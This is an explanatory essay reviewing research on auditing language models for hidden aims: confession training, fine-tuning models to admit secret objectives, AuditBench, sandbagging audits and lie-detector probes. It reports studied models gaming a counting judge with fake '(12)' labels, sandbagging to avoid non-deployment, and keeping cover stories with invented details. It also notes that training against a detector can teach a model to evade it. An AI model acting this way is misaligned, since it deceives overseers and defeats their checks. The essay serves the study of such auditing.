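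The name comes from the religious confessional. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also compares the method to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in and keep what they gained.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of bad behaviour that the confessions missed is higher. They would have missed about 9% of it if the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them.

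OpenAI also trained the model with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its real length, and this fooled the judge more and more often. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted almost every failure.

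Barak and colleagues think this happened because telling the truth was easier than lying. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution. Training will teach it to trick the judge. But if a false denial in the confession also fools the judge half the time, and a true admission convinces the judge more than half the time, the model earns more reward for its confession by admitting the trick. An admission is easy to check because the model can point to the fake.

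This argument applies only to misconduct the model can recognize. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Removing the penalty does not correct misunderstandings, in people or in models. The tests also provide little evidence about concealment, because they tempted the model to misbehave in its answer but gave it little reason to lie about this afterwards.

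In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to say plainly that it had failed, instead of saying it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but a safety assessor most needs to know the motive.

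The promise of no penalty also covers only the reward for the model's answer, which an admission can't lower. OpenAI wants to use confessions to diagnose bad behaviour, and developers who find it will presumably try to train it away, so a model that aimed to preserve its behaviour would still have a reason to hide it. It is unclear whether current models consider these consequences when they confess.

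### Teaching a model to admit a hidden aim

Developers can also train a model directly to confess. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 770 examples built from 385 school-level questions. For each question, the model answered correctly in one example and falsely in the other, and in both it then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. None of the examples involved a secret aim.

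The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden instruction. In one, it had to arrange travel for conference visitors but book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more, and keep this secret. Afterwards they asked it whether it had a hidden objective. The ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The fine-tuned version scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. When it had no hidden objective, it falsely claimed one at most 1% of the time. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the ordinary model revealed none.

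After the fine-tuning, the model completed the hidden tasks about as often as before and was just as good at avoiding detection by another AI model that monitored it. The training exposed the hidden aim without removing it, which is useful in an audit. But a developer who saw only the interviews might think the more candid model was also safer.

The 0.98 result is less impressive than it looks, because the hidden aim was written in the model's instructions and the model only had to repeat something it could still read. It might be unable to describe an aim it had picked up during training. The fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow a developer's instruction that conflicted with a user's (61% of the time, down from 72%). The instruction to keep the aim secret also came from a developer, so some of the admissions may show disobedience rather than honesty, as Li and colleagues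 acknowledge.

The model also had to learn to make the mistakes itself. When the researchers trained it only to admit false answers they had supplied, it revealed nothing about what its hidden aims were.

### Planting the answer in advance

Nevin could use soldiers' recorded diagnoses to measure how many falsely denied recent psychiatric care. No such record exists of a model's aims, but researchers can create one by training a model to have a secret and deny it. They then count how often an interviewer finds the secret.

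Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds of secretive model. One gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word, and the third followed a coded instruction. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This method and a similar one, in which the model wrote the user's next message, uncovered the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time but mostly failed to uncover the secret word.

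Spanish police officers must never suggest an answer to a victim, but this method, which makes a model finish a sentence, does little besides suggest answers. It worked because the researchers knew there was a secret to find. A model without a secret would also have to finish the sentence, and might invent something.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, covering 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. For example, some models subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and others encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. An AI investigator questions each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any of the guesses is right.

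| What the investigator could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus records of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus replies whose openings another AI had written | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

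Even with the best tool, the investigator missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of the audits. Trying to make the models honest worked worst, because they confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit and the investigator wasted time on false leads. A method that produces more confessions can therefore make an assessment less accurate.

All 56 models were hiding something, and the investigator always had to make ten guesses. The results therefore resemble a sensitivity, but they do not show how often an audit would accuse a model that had nothing to hide. Such false accusations could be common, since AuditBench's main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the ordinary version of Llama falsely admitted to things like hidden goals on 17–27% of the paper's yes-or-no questions.

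The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) accounted for both missed sandbaggers and false accusations. One team trained models to hide their abilities, and another had to identify them. To win outright, the second team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any innocent one was. It also had to present understandable evidence. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the ten detection methods used in that game reliably identified the sandbaggers.

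Shenoy and colleagues built a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. They trained it on hundreds of models in which they had planted known behaviours. On AuditBench it raised the success rate to 59%. Their paper gives 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for theirs, so the improvement may be tiny. The add-on produced at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models.

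Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without the add-on, but never mentioned the aim behind them. With the two sandbagging models from the earlier game, 33% of the answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with about 16% of answers from models that did not sandbag, so such an answer roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. Shenoy and colleagues name false alarms as a major weakness, because the add-on tends to make models with no planted behaviour report one from the training examples.

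An audit can also appear to miss a behaviour that the model barely has, in which case the model's denial is close to the truth. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a much easier test, in which their main models all showed the behaviour more than the original model did.

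### Secrets that nobody planted for a test

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent certain political topics, so these models conceal information without safety researchers having to train them to do so. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked such models 90 questions about subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they had the knowledge.

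The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a fact as disclosed if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, disclosed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects and 73% afterward. The fine-tuning data didn't cover the censored topics, so the additional facts must already have been in the model. No method removed all of the false statements.

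Honesty may not explain the whole improvement. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also made the answers more truthful, as did putting unrelated exchanges before the question. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their methods work by disrupting the model's ability to hide information. In the forum post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained a model on either true or false answers, then asked it the same 90 questions. Its answers changed in the same way after either kind of training. A model that becomes more open after "honesty training" has therefore not necessarily become more honest.

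If a model's answers about censored history change after treatment, an assessor can check the new answers against a book without knowing why they changed. The assessor has no such reference for new answers about the model's own aims after the same treatment.

### Records of what the model did

Police can check a person's answers by asking neighbours what they heard, and a developer can check a model's answers by reading the log of its actions. An admission makes the log much easier to use. Barak and colleagues point out that checking one fault a model has confessed to takes less work than searching an answer for every possible fault. After a denial, the assessor still has to search the whole log.

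Logs also show what a model did rather than what it was trying to do. In Li and colleagues' tests, the model completed its hidden task between 45% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. When it failed, an assessor looking for the finished result might have concluded that it had no hidden aim. The fine-tuned model reported the aim whether or not it had succeeded, so its answers could reveal an aim that a check of the outcome would miss.

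### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs of lying inside the model. They often use a probe, a simple formula that is fitted to the model's internal activity as it processes honest and dishonest statements and then used to score new ones. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that probes could easily detect when models with planted bad behaviour were about to misbehave. It left open whether the method would work on deception that arises naturally.

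Later results justify that caution. Cooney and colleagues tested three lie detectors. Two were probes, and the third used the probabilities a model assigned to its answers to unrelated questions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5. Typical scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had led the model to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 when training had taught it to lie.

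If a detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.83, a verdict of "honest" divides the odds of a lie by about 4.9. At 0.65, it divides them by only 1.9, and at 0.5 it leaves them unchanged.

A fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning, still scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had chosen training examples in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed, which gave this detector an advantage. They also point out that researchers can prove a model is lying only if they can detect what it really believes. The test therefore leaves out any liar that nobody can detect, just as police data leave out unreported assaults.

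A detector trained on some kinds of lie can also fail on others. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognize their own lies. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for kinds of lie that had appeared in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for new kinds, barely better than asking the model without this training. The detectors had apparently learned to recognize particular kinds of lie, such as denying an ability, rather than anything common to all lies.

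The K scale for defensiveness has a related weakness, because contented and defensive people can give the same answers. Probes can do even worse. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a contest in which each of the five probes tested tended to rate honest statements as more suspicious than dishonest ones on at least one unfamiliar set.

*Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, warns that rewarding a model during training for answers that a detector rates as honest can produce either an honest model or one that has learned to evade the detector. Both would pass that detector afterwards, so an assessor needs at least one detector that the developer has not used in training.

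### Asking differently

Rewording a question can help with models, though not always in the same direction as with people. Hopkins and colleagues found that models identified lies better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Casademunt and colleagues found the same with the censored models. When they showed a model its own answer as another model's work, it judged the answer almost as well as an uncensored model could. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it answered yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

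Labels in questions also discouraged disclosure, as they do with victims of abuse. Li and colleagues' model was less forthcoming when asked whether it had done anything harmful than when asked about a hidden objective. Some of the hidden objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were not obviously harmful. The researchers also suspect that earlier training had made the model reluctant to apply words like "unsafe" to itself.

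Spain's police protocol recommends open questions, but Li and colleagues got the most information from their model by starting with a multiple-choice question. Once the model had picked the honest option, it tended to stick with that answer and add details. When they started by asking what its secret objective was, it more often denied having one or refused to answer.

### Asking again

Asking a question repeatedly can expose a lie that asking it once would miss. Suppose a model has learned to deny something but gives the true answer one time in five. If an assessor asks ten times, the chance of at least one true answer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But the chance that most of the ten answers are true is only 0.6%, so an assessor who accepts the majority answer will almost always accept the lie. Rewording the question helps only if the model has not learned to deny the same thing when asked in other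 words.

Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a secret aim and an innocent cover story, then made it begin its reply by stating the secret aim. It mentioned the cover story in 97–100% of the interviews. The researchers normally accepted a detail if it appeared in at least half of ten interviews, so the cover story would have passed. Claude often invented further details to support the cover story, although it sometimes told the truth in its last reply.

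Contradictory answers do not prove that a model lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared models' answers under pressure with their apparent beliefs and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Hopkins and colleagues used a similar comparison to collect examples of lies, then had GPT-5 review them with all the relevant information, which changed about a quarter of the labels. Some models had been unsure and given a different answer the second time. A model may also hold different beliefs while playing a company's press officer.

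### What only a model's assessor can do

A developer can train a copy of a model to be candid and leave the original alone, an option the police don't have when they interview a victim. Li and colleagues tried this by showing their fine-tuned model the record of a task that the ordinary GPT-4.1 had carried out. The fine-tuned model revealed less about the hidden aim than when it had done the task itself, and the cover stories misled it more, but it still did far better than the ordinary model.

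*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes putting an honest persona in an add-on that developers switch off while the model does its normal work, so training the persona cannot alter the model's ordinary behaviour. With the add-on switched on for an interview, the model differs slightly from the one people use, so its honest answers are evidence about the original only if it has access to the same knowledge.

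Without this separation, training on the answers can change what a model says without changing what it does, as Li and colleagues' fine-tuning did. The AuditBench researchers changed the answers in the opposite direction. Many of their models readily confessed at first, so the researchers trained them on conversations with the confessions removed. The models then confessed far less but still showed the planted behaviour.

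### What a model's assessor lacks

Police can learn from later assaults which denials misled them, but testers may never put a model in the situation where it would act on a hidden aim. Assessors therefore have to estimate their miss rates from models with planted traits, which may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

Cywiński and colleagues found that testing tools on models with a planted secret can give misleading results. In an early draft of their paper, tools that read internal activity worked unrealistically well on models with a secret word, because the training examples had all concerned the secret and left obvious traces of it throughout the models' activity. The tools' advantage shrank after the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. A trait that emerges gradually during long and varied training might leave even fainter traces.

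In AuditBench, the investigator's success rate depended heavily on which planted models it audited. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The rate was 22% for the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is hiding something, and the audit never accuses an innocent model. If the audit catches 51% of models that are hiding something, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If it catches 22%, the chance is still 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which planted models best represent the difficulty of auditing future systems, and recommend testing every tool on many kinds of planted models.
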